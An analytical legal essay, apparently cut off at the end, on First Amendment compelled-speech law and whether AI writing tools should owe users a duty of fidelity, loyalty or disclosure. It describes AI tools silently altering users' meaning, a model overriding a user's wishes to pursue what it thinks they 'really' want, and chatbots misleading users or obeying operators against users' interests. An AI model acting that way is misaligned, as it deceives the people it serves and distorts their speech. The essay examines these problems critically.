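It could, depending on what the law requires. Speech is compelled when a law forces a person to express, carry or alter a message against their will, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution usually forbids this. Courts would almost certainly strike down a state law that ordered writing tools to soften complaints, but a law requiring the tools to show users which words had changed would have a good chance of surviving. The outcome for a ban on undisclosed material changes is harder to predict, because courts have not decided whether a company that edits text by machine is expressing anything of its own.

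### Why the user has no constitutional claim

The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so a vendor whose tool turns "not" into "now" does not violate the customer's freedom of speech. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) to a private organisation that ran public access television channels in New York. It held that opening a forum for other people's speech does not make an organisation part of the state.

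The rule would not protect a city that built an editing tool into its online complaints form and altered what residents wrote. The First Amendment also bars officials from threatening a vendor into suppressing a message for them, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024).

Ordinarily, the First Amendment gives customers no claim when a vendor's tool changes their words, but it may give the vendor a defence against a law meant to protect those customers.

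### When the state may not dictate a message

The Supreme Court developed the compelled speech doctrine in cases about newspapers, license plates and a parade. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in any newspaper that attacked their record. The Court held that editors decide what goes into a newspaper, whether or not they do so fairly.

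In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the US Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not make an individual use his own car to display an ideological message he rejected. The state had prosecuted George Maynard, a Jehovah's Witness, for covering up its motto, "Live Free or Die", on his number plates.

*Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) applied the rule against compelled speech to statements of fact. North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. The Court struck the law down even though the figures were true, because forcing speakers to add something they would have left out changes what they say. It suggested that the state publish the figures itself.

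In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Massachusetts could not make the organisers of Boston's St Patrick's Day parade admit a gay and lesbian group marching under its own banner, even though the organisers let in nearly everyone else and had no single message. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court ruled against law schools that objected to giving military recruiters the same access as other employers. It reasoned that equal access left the schools free to say what they wanted and did not express a view on their behalf. The schools also had to send emails announcing where the recruiters would be, but the Court treated the emails as incidental to a rule about conduct.

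The U.S. Supreme Court synthesized most of these cases in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had limited large platforms' freedom to remove, demote or label users' posts. The Court sent the challenges to both laws back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, but Justice Kagan explained why Texas would probably lose over the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube. An order to carry someone else's views raises a First Amendment problem only if it would alter the company's own expression. Selecting and arranging other people's posts under published standards counts as such expression. Texas also could not justify its law by wanting a better balance of opinions.

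Whether a court upholds a law often depends on which standard it applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) compares the three standards that courts use for compelled speech.

| Standard | Where it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate what someone says, unless an exception applies | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
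| *Central Hudson*, a form of intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

Courts rarely uphold laws under strict scrutiny but usually uphold them under *Zauderer*. They also apply a version of intermediate scrutiny to laws that burden speech without targeting its content.

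### Does an AI tool express anything?

The best-known ruling on this question comes from a Florida lawsuit against Character Technologies, a chatbot company. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself, alleging that the company's chatbots had pushed him to do it. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue, writing that she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Judge rejects AI chatbots' free speech defense following teen's death*. She found that the company had not adequately explained why "words strung together" by a language model are speech, Legal Newsline reports. She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive those words.

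FIRE, a free speech group, calls the judge's analysis "cursory" on its page about *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

Later cases have not settled the point. In September 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota refused to block a state ban on AI "nudification", which adds realistic nudity to pictures of people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes that decision mainly to xAI's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

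Courts have less difficulty when the tool's user is the one objecting. Christopher Kohls used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a parody of a campaign advertisement, then challenged a California law on deceptive election content. The parody was Kohls's speech even though he made it with AI, and in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge blocked most of the law.

Scholars disagree about whether AI output is protected before anyone adopts it. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) argue that it generally is. They see some force in the claim that a company speaks through its model, since it chooses the training data and corrects the results, much as a publisher hires reporters and sets rules for them. But they admit that this claim is hard to defend for sentences no employee wrote or foresaw. Their stronger argument is that readers have a right to receive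 the output. Courts protect foreign propaganda partly for the sake of its recipients, and a ban on reading Aristotle would be unconstitutional although Aristotle has no rights. They add that people use AI to create their own speech, so the First Amendment should protect AI as it protects cameras and recorders.

Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that when a model produces output, no one with First Amendment rights is communicating. The model has no such rights. Its makers cannot predict what it will write, and they no more speak through it than parents speak through their child. He argues that users prompt a model because they want something other than their own thoughts. Salib would still protect output to some degree, as something people listen to or a tool they speak with, but he would let courts review indirect burdens on it more leniently. He mainly wants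 to leave room for safety laws, such as limits on output that helps people build weapons.

Salib's argument is strong for a chatbot answering a question but weak for a proofreader. A customer who wants version A of the roofer review wants their own thought unchanged, with better punctuation. Salib himself lists editing and proofreading among the ways AI helps people speak. Version C fits his account better, because neither the customer nor anyone at the vendor thought of the accusation about the money. But even version C becomes the customer's speech once the customer knowingly posts it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that human speech keeps its protection when it passes through a language model.

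The dispute therefore matters more for a writing tool's vendor than for its user. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Barrett considered when automation might break the link to a human choice. If people decide to remove certain posts and write an algorithm to do it, the algorithm carries out their decision. She was less sure that the link holds when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets the tool determine what that means. A vendor that tells an AI tool to "improve" whatever a customer types leaves at least as much for the tool to decide.

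Vendors also have a reason not to press the argument too far, because insisting that the output is their own expression makes it harder to claim protection under Section 230, which covers only content from someone else. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's video recommendations were the company's own expression and that Section 230 therefore didn't protect them.

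### An order to soften complaints

Suppose a state worries that harsh reviews are ruining small businesses. It orders every writing tool to soften criticism of local firms and add the sentence "Other customers may have had a better experience." A customer who asks for a grammar check on a complaint about a roofer gets back a version that says the roofer was "slightly delayed" and ends with the state's sentence.

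The law compels the customer's speech most plainly if a review site applies the tool after the customer presses "post". The sentence then appears under the customer's name, and the customer has no chance to delete it. Maynard was arguably better off, because other drivers knew that the state had chosen the words on his number plates. A neighbour reading the review would think the customer wrote all of it.

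The state's best reply is that nobody has to use a writing tool, and that a customer who sees a draft can remove the added sentence. This weakens the claim that the state has forced the customer to say anything, but the state would still be altering private speech to make it kinder to businesses. Since the order applies to criticism but not praise, it favours one viewpoint, so a court would apply strict scrutiny and very probably strike it down.

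The vendor could also object, since the state would be deciding what its product writes. However, whether the vendor is a speaker hardly affects the result. Salib's more lenient review applies to laws that burden speech indirectly, such as a rule about loudspeakers, but this law targets what people say about roofers.

xAI has made the vendor's version of this argument against Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, the anti-discrimination statute that President Trump's executive order targeted. xAI sued in April 2026, before the statute was due to take effect in June. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026), it claims that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the statute would force it to change its training data and system prompts to suit the state. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination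 Law* (2026) quotes its complaint that developers would have to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". xAI also says the law burdens its users' speech, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes.

No court has ruled on these claims. The federal government joined the case on xAI's side, though its complaint focused on equal protection. The court then paused the case and barred Colorado from enforcing the statute against xAI until the court rules on a request for an injunction, which xAI has not yet filed. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* showed no such ruling by mid-November. Meanwhile, Colorado repealed the statute and replaced it with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado AI Act 2026*. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*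 reports that the new version drops many of the disputed provisions, so some or all of xAI's claims may no longer matter.

xAI's argument would be much stronger against the order to soften reviews. Colorado was mainly regulating decisions about who gets a job or a loan, which looks more like the conduct in *FAIR* than like an editor's choice of words. The claim that Colorado exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity, and so took sides, is a more serious objection.

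### A ban on undisclosed changes

A state could instead leave the wording unregulated but forbid a tool from materially changing a message without telling the user. The vendor could comply by preserving the meaning, pointing out the change or declining the job. Version A would be lawful, but Version C would be lawful only if the tool told the customer it had added an accusation.

The state would defend this law by treating the vendor as a conduit, as many courts treat interpreters. Nobody would say the telegraph operator who turned two bouquets into two hundred was expressing himself. Congress already forbids telephone relay operators from altering the conversations they relay. *Moody* also helps the state, because Facebook's feed is its own product, assembled from many people's posts under published standards, while an edited review is one person's statement, which the vendor returns to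 them to use as their own.

A related argument is that vendors are common carriers. Railways, telegraph companies and telephone companies offered to serve everyone, and the law required them to do so without discrimination. Texas defended its platform law partly on this basis. In the Florida case, the Eleventh Circuit said that a state cannot remove a company's First Amendment rights by labelling it a common carrier. The majority in *Moody* did not resolve the point, and Justice Thomas wrote separately that the lower courts should still consider the doctrine.

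The common carrier argument suits transcription and automatic translation fairly well, since both undertake to pass on what someone said. It suits rewriting tools badly, because a carrier delivers what it received and these tools are meant to change it. The traditional duty also required common carriers to accept everyone's messages, while a fidelity duty governs what a vendor does with a message after accepting it.

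The vendor's description of its service to customers is a better guide than the label to whether a law on fidelity would compel speech. In 2017, two judges of the federal appeals court in Washington explained why net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to carry lawful traffic without favouritism, did not violate the providers' freedom of speech. The rules applied to providers that offered access to everything online, but not to a provider that openly sold a filtered service, because it would be exercising editorial judgment. Those rules no longer exist, but the same distinction would separate a "Proofread" button from one marked "Make it kinder", which openly offers to change the user's tone.

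The vendor's strongest argument is that editing is expression, even when a customer orders it. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples, although each site would have told the couple's own story. A vendor that objects to racist abuse could make the same argument against polishing it. But the designer planned to create every site herself, and both sides had agreed that the sites would express her views. A company whose software processes millions of texts that no employee reads has a much weaker case, and the ban would also let the company refuse the job.

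The vendor could add that, under *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the government may not punish falsehood simply because it is false. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. A tool that reports "now fixed" has, at worst, misstated what the customer typed. The state would have to identify a recognised harm, and it has one if people rely on the tool because of how the vendor describes it, since the First Amendment does not protect deceptive commercial speech.

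Courts would most likely apply intermediate scrutiny to a ban limited to tools that correct, translate or transcribe. A judge would have to read both texts to apply the ban, but the Supreme Court held in a 2022 case about billboards that needing to read a message does not by itself make a rule content-based. The ban would treat a change from "not" to "now" the same as the reverse. It would probably survive if the state had good evidence that such changes are common and harmful. Extending it to every AI writing product would invite strict scrutiny. For example, a church that offered its members a tool for making angry emails more forgiving would have a serious claim to be expressing its own values.

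A fidelity law would be safest from a compelled-speech challenge if it only enforced vendors' own promises. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers had promised a source anonymity and then named him. The Supreme Court let him sue, reasoning that the newspapers had imposed the restriction on themselves. A vendor that advertises that its tool preserves the user's meaning has restricted itself in much the same way.

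### A duty to show what changed

The mildest of these laws would require a tool to show its user every change, perhaps by marking "not" and "now" in different colours when one replaces the other. The law wouldn't forbid any edits, but a vendor could challenge it as compelled speech because it would make the vendor display something. The state would ask a court to apply the lenient *Zauderer* standard.

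That standard comes from a 1985 case about an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require that disclosure because a business has little constitutional interest in withholding purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own services.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) narrowed the exception. California had required licensed clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to this notice, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. California also required unlicensed clinics to state in their advertising, in as many as 13 languages, that they were unlicensed. The Court found this requirement unduly burdensome even if *Zauderer* applied, noting that a two-word billboard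 would also have to carry the government's 29-word statement.

Since then, companies have argued that many kinds of facts are controversial. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the Ninth Circuit upheld a notice about mobile phone radiation in 2019, but courts later rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit also blocked a California law requiring platforms to report how they moderate hate speech, misinformation and other disputed categories. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges are more suspicious of disclosures that portray a product as harmful than of those that only explain how it works.

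A marked comparison of two texts is about as factual as a disclosure can be, because it shows which words the tool changed without judging whether the changes were good. The mental health warnings that California will soon require on social media are different. The trade group NetChoice is challenging them for making platforms "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, as Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports. Calvert (2026) argues in *The Right Not to Speak* that such warnings are subjective government opinions and probably unconstitutional. A law that made a writing tool announce "This edit may misrepresent you" would face a similar objection. So would a law that made the vendor decide which changes were material, because careful readers might disagree.

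The vendor's best argument may be that *Zauderer* doesn't apply, since a list of edits is not an advertisement and doesn't correct a misleading one. A recent case over AI disclosures gives this argument some support. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains personal information. xAI sued, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he classed the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. He was inclined to think them factual and uncontroversial, but he preferred the stricter *Central Hudson* standard because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising.

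Bernal also warned that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning once the parties had produced evidence about whether the summaries are useful. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A brief supporting the law in *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) urges that court to apply *Zauderer* instead. The court's ruling could determine which standard applies in the western states to a duty to show changes.

That duty has a fair chance of being upheld under either standard. Consumer curiosity alone does not usually count as a substantial interest, but a customer needs to know what a tool did to a sentence before posting it. The disclosure bears on that decision much more directly than a summary of training data would. The burden depends on the rule's design. Florida and Texas had required platforms to give users reasons for removing or altering their posts. The Eleventh Circuit thought it too burdensome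 to explain millions of decisions a day, while the Fifth Circuit thought platforms could expand their existing complaints systems. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court left that disagreement to the lower courts. Listing changes takes less effort than giving reasons, because software can do it automatically. But a rule that made a phone list every corrected typo or mark each word of a complete rewrite would be harder to defend.

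It also matters who has to see the changes. If the state required a public label, such as "AI changed this review", the customer would have to convey a message they might not want to, much like the fundraisers in *Riley*. Someone who writes English as a second language may have good reason to keep the help private. In *Kohls*, California's law required a label in type as large as the largest text in the video, and the judge found that the label would have filled Kohls's whole screen. Showing the changes only to the user avoids this problem and still lets the user correct them.

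### The European starting point

Europe protects people from compelled speech too. In *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that a bakery did not have to make a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage", a message its owners opposed. The court relied partly on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. A vendor could invoke the same article against an order to soften reviews.

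But Article 10 can also require a state to act. In *Özgür Gündem v. Turkey* (2000), a newspaper had suffered killings and attacks that the authorities did little to prevent or investigate. The European Court of Human Rights held that freedom of expression may require protective measures even in relations between private individuals. A European government could therefore defend a fidelity law as protecting the user's expression. This argument has no real equivalent under the First Amendment. The law would still have to be clear and proportionate, because companies also have rights under Article 10.

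This duty to protect is limited. In *Appleby v. United Kingdom* (2003), the private owner of a shopping centre stopped campaigners from collecting signatures there. They lost their case because they could still use the old town centre, go door to door or write to the newspapers. The court said a state might have to intervene if a private owner's ban prevented any effective exercise of free expression. California had gone further by giving people a right to hand out leaflets in shopping centres, and the US Supreme Court upheld that right in *PruneYard* (1980) because the owner was not expressing anything.

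The customer in version B would probably fail the *Appleby* test, since they can correct the review or write it without the tool. A user has a better argument if X mistranslates their posts for readers abroad, especially if they cannot turn off or correct the translation. But they could still publish their own translation, and national authorities have considerable freedom in balancing the user's rights against the platform's.

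## Should AI writing tools owe a fidelity duty, and in what form?

AI writing tools should owe a fidelity duty when the user asks only for a correction, a translation or a transcript. In those cases the vendor knows what has to stay the same, and a court can compare the output with the original. Tools that rewrite or compose need more freedom, so for them a duty to show the user what changed, backed by ordinary negligence law, is probably enough. Platforms that rewrite posts unasked should face the strictest rules, because the writers usually have no chance to object before readers see the result.

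### Four possible duties

A duty to show changes would apply whenever a tool reworks a user's text, whatever the user asked for. The tool would have to mark each change and let the user recover the original, so that the user could undo an unwanted edit before anyone else reads it. A regulator could enforce the duty with orders and fines. If the vendor had failed to keep the original available, a court could accept the user's account of it. The user's device could store the original, so the vendor would not need an archive of private drafts.

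A ban on undisclosed material changes would protect users who asked only for correction, translation or transcription. A vendor that relied on disclosure would have to make the change easy to notice. Marking a material change in the same colour as forty corrected commas should not count, and a notice about a translation would have to be in a language the user reads. The remedy could follow the German contract for work, with a correction or refund whether or not the vendor was careless, and damages only if it was. Few people would sue over one altered review, so the law might also need a fixed sum like the $500 available under New York's false advertising statute.

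A duty of reasonable care would apply when the vendor could foresee that a mistake might hurt someone. It could protect a patient or the roofer as well as the user, and the remedy would be damages. The care required would rise with the stakes and with the difficulty of checking the output. American judges sometimes express this idea with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which calls for a precaution if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. For an editing tool, the expected loss per text is roughly

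e × m × L

where e is the rate of serious errors, m is the chance that the user misses one, and L is the average loss when that happens. Suppose a tool reverses the meaning of one text in 10,000. If users of a review site miss half of these errors and lose $20 each time, the expected loss is a tenth of a cent per review. That would justify an automatic check for changed negatives and numbers, but not a human editor. If a hospital patient cannot check a translated consent form at all, and a mistake costs $500,000 on average, the expected loss is $50 per form, which would pay for a bilingual reviewer. These numbers are invented, but they show why one standard of care would not suit both uses.

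A duty of loyalty would forbid changes that serve the vendor or a third party at the user's expense. A review site would breach it if its editing tool softened complaints more when the roofer bought advertisements. The traditional remedy for disloyalty is to make the wrongdoer hand over the profit. That would suit such a case well, because the site might gain a great deal from thousands of softened complaints while each customer lost almost nothing.

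The table assumes that the roofer's customer pressed a button marked "Proofread".

| Duty | Version A | Version B | Version C | Platform rewrites a post unasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show changes | Complies if the tool marks the edits | Complies if the tool marks "now" | Complies if the tool marks the new wording | Breach unless the author sees the new text before readers do |
| No undisclosed material change | Complies | Breach | Breach | Breach if the meaning changed, provided the ban covers unrequested edits |
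| Reasonable care | Complies | Breach if a careful vendor would have caught the error | Breach on the same condition, and the roofer might also have a claim | Breach more likely, because the author could not check |
| Loyalty | Complies | Breach only if the vendor tilted the tool in the roofer's favour | Breach only if the vendor stood to gain from harsher reviews | Breach if the platform misstates the post to attract visitors |

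No single duty covers every case. The duty to show changes would allow a tool to return version C if it marked the accusation. A duty of loyalty would not cover innocent mistakes, which probably account for most unfaithful edits. The ban on undisclosed changes covers versions B and C best, but a legislature would have to extend it expressly to platforms, because it protects authors who asked "only for correction", not those who asked for nothing.

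### Does a vendor owe its users loyalty?

The idea that technology companies should owe loyalty to their users comes from privacy law. *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (Balkin, 2015) describes an information fiduciary as someone who takes on special duties because of their relationship with another person. Doctors and lawyers, for example, learn their clients' secrets and may not use them against the clients. *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) applies the idea to social media companies, whose users are vulnerable to surveillance and manipulation.

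Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and the law professor David Pozen are the best-known critics of the information fiduciary model. They argue that it "could cure at most a small fraction" of the problems with online platforms, in a passage quoted in the LPE Project's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*. One of their objections is that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit from the practices that harm users. They also note in the LPE Project's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* that a client normally understands and approves the basic terms of a fiduciary relationship, whereas surveys suggested that over two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know the company classified their interests and traits.

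*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) addresses the objection that a duty of loyalty to users would conflict with corporate law. The best answer is that directors have to pursue profit within the law, so a statute requiring loyalty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders, just as environmental law does. But Khan and Pozen are right that a company whose income depends on advertising will constantly have reasons to test that limit.

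Both objections are weaker for a paid proofreading tool than for a social network. The customer understands the main term, that the tool will fix the grammar and leave the rest alone. The vendor earns its money from subscriptions, so it has little to gain from changing the customer's opinion of, say, a roofer. The objections are strong again when a platform with advertisers supplies the tool for free.

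A full fiduciary duty would still be too demanding, since a vendor serving millions of people cannot put each one's interests first as a lawyer would. Richards and Hartzog's *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* proposes a narrower approach, which the Berkman Klein Center (2020) describes as a "no conflict" rule against self-dealing with people's data and online experiences. Courts could presume that certain practices are disloyal and let the company prove otherwise. For example, if a site's tool softened complaints about the site's advertisers more than complaints about other firms, the company would have to explain the difference.

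Critics have called Hartzog and Richards's data loyalty proposal vague. In *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (2022), they respond by adding specific rules for five activities, including influencing people and mediating between them. An editing tool can do both. A ban on paying to change how a tool edits other people's words would be clear enough to enforce without a general theory of loyalty.

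*A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* raises the question of whether loyalty means obedience or acting in people's best interests. A customer who sends a furious complaint may regret it the next day, so a tool that quietly made the complaint polite could be defended as serving the customer's best interests. For editing, loyalty should mean obeying the user on meaning. The tool can warn the customer that the message sounds angry, but the customer must decide what to say.

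### Is a writing tool more like a book or a compass?

*Negligent AI Speech*, from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, summarises a 2023 essay in which the law professor Jane Bambauer argues that whether a vendor owes its users a duty of care depends on their relationship. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that a mushroom is safe to eat, she thinks courts should start by treating the answer like a Google search result or a mass media product. Publishers of those rarely owe a duty to get the facts right. The vendor of a specialised medical or legal tool might owe more, because users rely on the tool as they would on a professional.

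Bambauer's presumption resembles the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and the court held that its publisher had no duty to check the contents. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* relies on *Winter* to argue that product liability law was not meant to cover products like AI outputs.

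*Winter* helps the user of a proofreading tool more than this suggests, because the court contrasted the encyclopedia with aeronautical charts, which pilots use much as they use a compass. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product. A chatbot's advice about mushrooms is like the encyclopedia. A grammar-correction button that changes "not" to "now" is closer to a faulty compass, because the customer relied on it to perform a task, not to give an opinion.

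Tools also differ in how easily their output can be checked. A writer on The Volokh Conspiracy observes that a reporter can reduce the risk of libel by checking a particular story, whereas an AI company may be unable to check each output. That is a fair defence for a chatbot, but a weaker one for an editing tool, which always has the source text to check against. Courts should therefore apply Bambauer's presumption to tools that answer questions or compose, but drop it for tools that undertake to preserve a text.

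### Where truth and fidelity conflict

Wachter and colleagues propose a duty of truth that vendors would meet through open, democratic processes. According to the University of Oxford (2024), this would include openness about training data and a model's limitations, as well as fact checking and confidence scores built into the model's outputs.

Only some of these measures would suit an editing tool. A vendor can easily publish its tool's limitations, including how often it changes a "not". Fact checking is riskier. Suppose the customer writes that the roofer has no licence, and an outdated database lists one. A tool that corrected the sentence, instead of flagging the discrepancy, would be unfaithful and wrong. A confidence score would also need a different meaning, because the tool cannot estimate whether a particular roof leaks. It might instead estimate how likely it is that its edit preserved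 what the customer wrote.

A legislature that imposed duties of both fidelity and truth would need to state what each one covers. The simplest division applies fidelity to the user's text and truth to anything the tool adds in its own name, such as a comment in the margin. A translated post is the difficult case, because readers as well as the author may see a warning about its accuracy. Readers should see the warning if the doubt is about the translation. Publishing a warning about the author's facts goes beyond translating, so a platform that does this should make clear that the comment is its own.

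### What does "make this stronger" allow?

An instruction should waive the duty only for the kind of change it describes. "Make this stronger" permits blunter words and a firmer tone, so a tool could fairly change the roofer line to "The roofer turned up two days late and still hasn't fixed the leak properly." The instruction would not permit "The roofer never touched the leak", which removes the partial repair, and certainly not version C.

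A user who asks for a scathing review based on one line is asking for new sentences and perhaps some exaggeration, but not new facts. A user who tells the tool to invent details waives the duty of fidelity altogether and cannot complain that the details are false. The roofer being reviewed never agreed to that waiver and can still sue for defamation.

Labels such as "Improve" are less clear, because the user only clicked a word the vendor chose. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and the same approach would work here. "Improve" plausibly covers clarity, flow and politeness, but it is much harder to read as permission to turn "might be a useful tool" into a prediction of a revolution, as the imaginary tool does in Tsirtsis and colleagues' example.

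A waiver should also be deliberate and limited to the text at hand. A clause in the terms of service that lets the vendor modify content is not a request to change the meaning of a complaint. A tool that stores past conversations should not treat a user's earlier request for a more forceful cover letter as a request for a more forceful statement to the police. If the user's wishes are unclear, the tool can ask or offer two versions.

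### Objections and replies

Users often want their words changed. Writers in the main study by Röttger and colleagues usually preferred the AI's version, which a strict duty might deny them. This is a good reason to leave tools largely free to rewrite, but it does not justify hiding the changes. A user who likes a bolder sentence can keep it after seeing what changed, and approval without that information is weak evidence of what people want.

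A more technical objection is that meaning can't be measured exactly. Two careful readers may disagree about whether removing "perhaps" from a student's essay is a material change. Libel courts face the same difficulty and still decide what an ordinary reader would understand. A statute could limit the uncertainty by letting regulators fine vendors only for changes to negatives, numbers, names, dates and who did what to whom. Users could sue over other changes but would have to prove that they were material. The list would miss some serious distortions, such as an ironic post turned into a sincere one, but vendors would know in advance what they could be fined for.

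Opponents could also argue that existing law is enough. In the EU, it largely is for consumers with a claim against the vendor of a proofreading tool, because the Digital Content Directive already requires the tool to perform as people reasonably expect. The directive does not cover people who use a tool mainly for work, such as freelance translators. Existing law is much less adequate in the United States, where a vendor's terms can defeat most of a customer's claim. A new duty would therefore add the most protection in the United States, for professional users, and against platforms that alter posts without being asked.

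The objection that liability would make vendors too cautious deserves more weight. A vendor that feared lawsuits might stop offering translation in languages where its error rate was high, and people who speak those languages often have no affordable alternative. Its tool might also return stiff, literal prose to a second-language writer who needed a confident letter. Lidsky and Daves argue in *Inevitable Errors* that defamation law should leave "breathing space" for hallucinations. Under their proposal, companies that warned users about the risk and kept search records for a limited time would receive the more lenient treatment that the common law gives to distributors of information, such as bookshops.

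A similar bargain could work for editing tools. General warnings did little in the experiments by Röttger and colleagues, so a vendor should have to show the specific changes instead. The records could stay with the user. A vendor that met both conditions and tested its tool properly would owe a correction or a refund for a rare mistake, but no damages. It would then have little reason to withdraw a useful translator. A vendor that knew its tool often reversed the meaning of sentences would remain fully liable.

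Finally, a tool should not have to be faithful to a threat or a libel. None of the four duties would require it to polish a message threatening to burn down the roofer's house. The vendor could refuse, or it could offer a milder version as long as it told the user that the text was milder. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, takes the second approach in a similar case. Under it, a model asked for a roommate advertisement with the words "No white people" should write the advertisement without that condition and explain why.

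People sometimes need a threat to be translated faithfully. Someone who receives a threatening message in Turkish has to know what it says, and so do the police. A translator that turned "I will kill you" into "I am very upset with you" could put the recipient in danger. The same document therefore lets models translate, summarise or correct sensitive material that the user supplies, even if they would refuse to write it themselves.

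### What vendors already promise

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It is organised around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The first is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls "the foundation", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The other four are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

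Faithfulness to a user's intent differs from fidelity to the user's text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, explains that the model should grasp what people actually want and not just follow instructions word for word. In editing, this would help a user who types "the leak is now fixed" in a message full of complaints about the leak, since the model could ask whether "now" was a slip for "not". But a model could also decide that an angry customer really wants a refund, and soften the complaint because polite customers get refunds more often.

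OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Its example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made. This is the right rule for an editing tool, and it matches the version of loyalty that means following the user's decisions about meaning.

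In another new example, reported in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026), a user who mentioned a pregnancy in a different conversation asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. The message should not reveal the pregnancy. Most people would agree, so the example settles little. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for difficult cases. A better test would have been whether to keep a student's "perhaps" in a persuasive essay.

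Earlier versions of the Model Spec dealt with editing more directly. The February 2025 version told models translating or reformatting a text not to make changes the user had not requested. The October 2025 version contains a stricter-sounding rule that a model should output only "material drawn from the user's own input", but that rule belongs to the exception for sensitive material. It is meant to stop a model from adding dangerous details, so it would not apply to an ordinary review.

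Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has an example closer to the roofer review. It says that when a user wants to improve the flow of anessay, substantive edits to the content would interpret the request too liberally. This is nearly the ban on undisclosed material changes, extended to a mild form of rewriting. But the constitution describes what Anthropic hopes Claude will do, and an Anthropic model made the edit that reversed a student's point about self-driving cars, although that model predates the document.

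These guidelines do least to secure loyalty to the user when another company builds the tool. Many writing apps run on a model that the app's developer rents from OpenAI. Under the 2025 Model Spec, the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and Mowshowitz reports that this hierarchy is fundamentally unchanged. In one of the 2025 examples, a developer tells a chatbot to hide which model it runs on, and the approved reply to a user who asks directly is that it is "not sure". OpenAI adds that using its models to mislead people may violate its usage policies. Even so, if a review site told the model to soften criticism of advertisers, the model might comply. A legal duty should therefore fall on the company that offers the tool to the public, which can seek compensation from the model's maker under their contract.

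### Could a user enforce a published promise?

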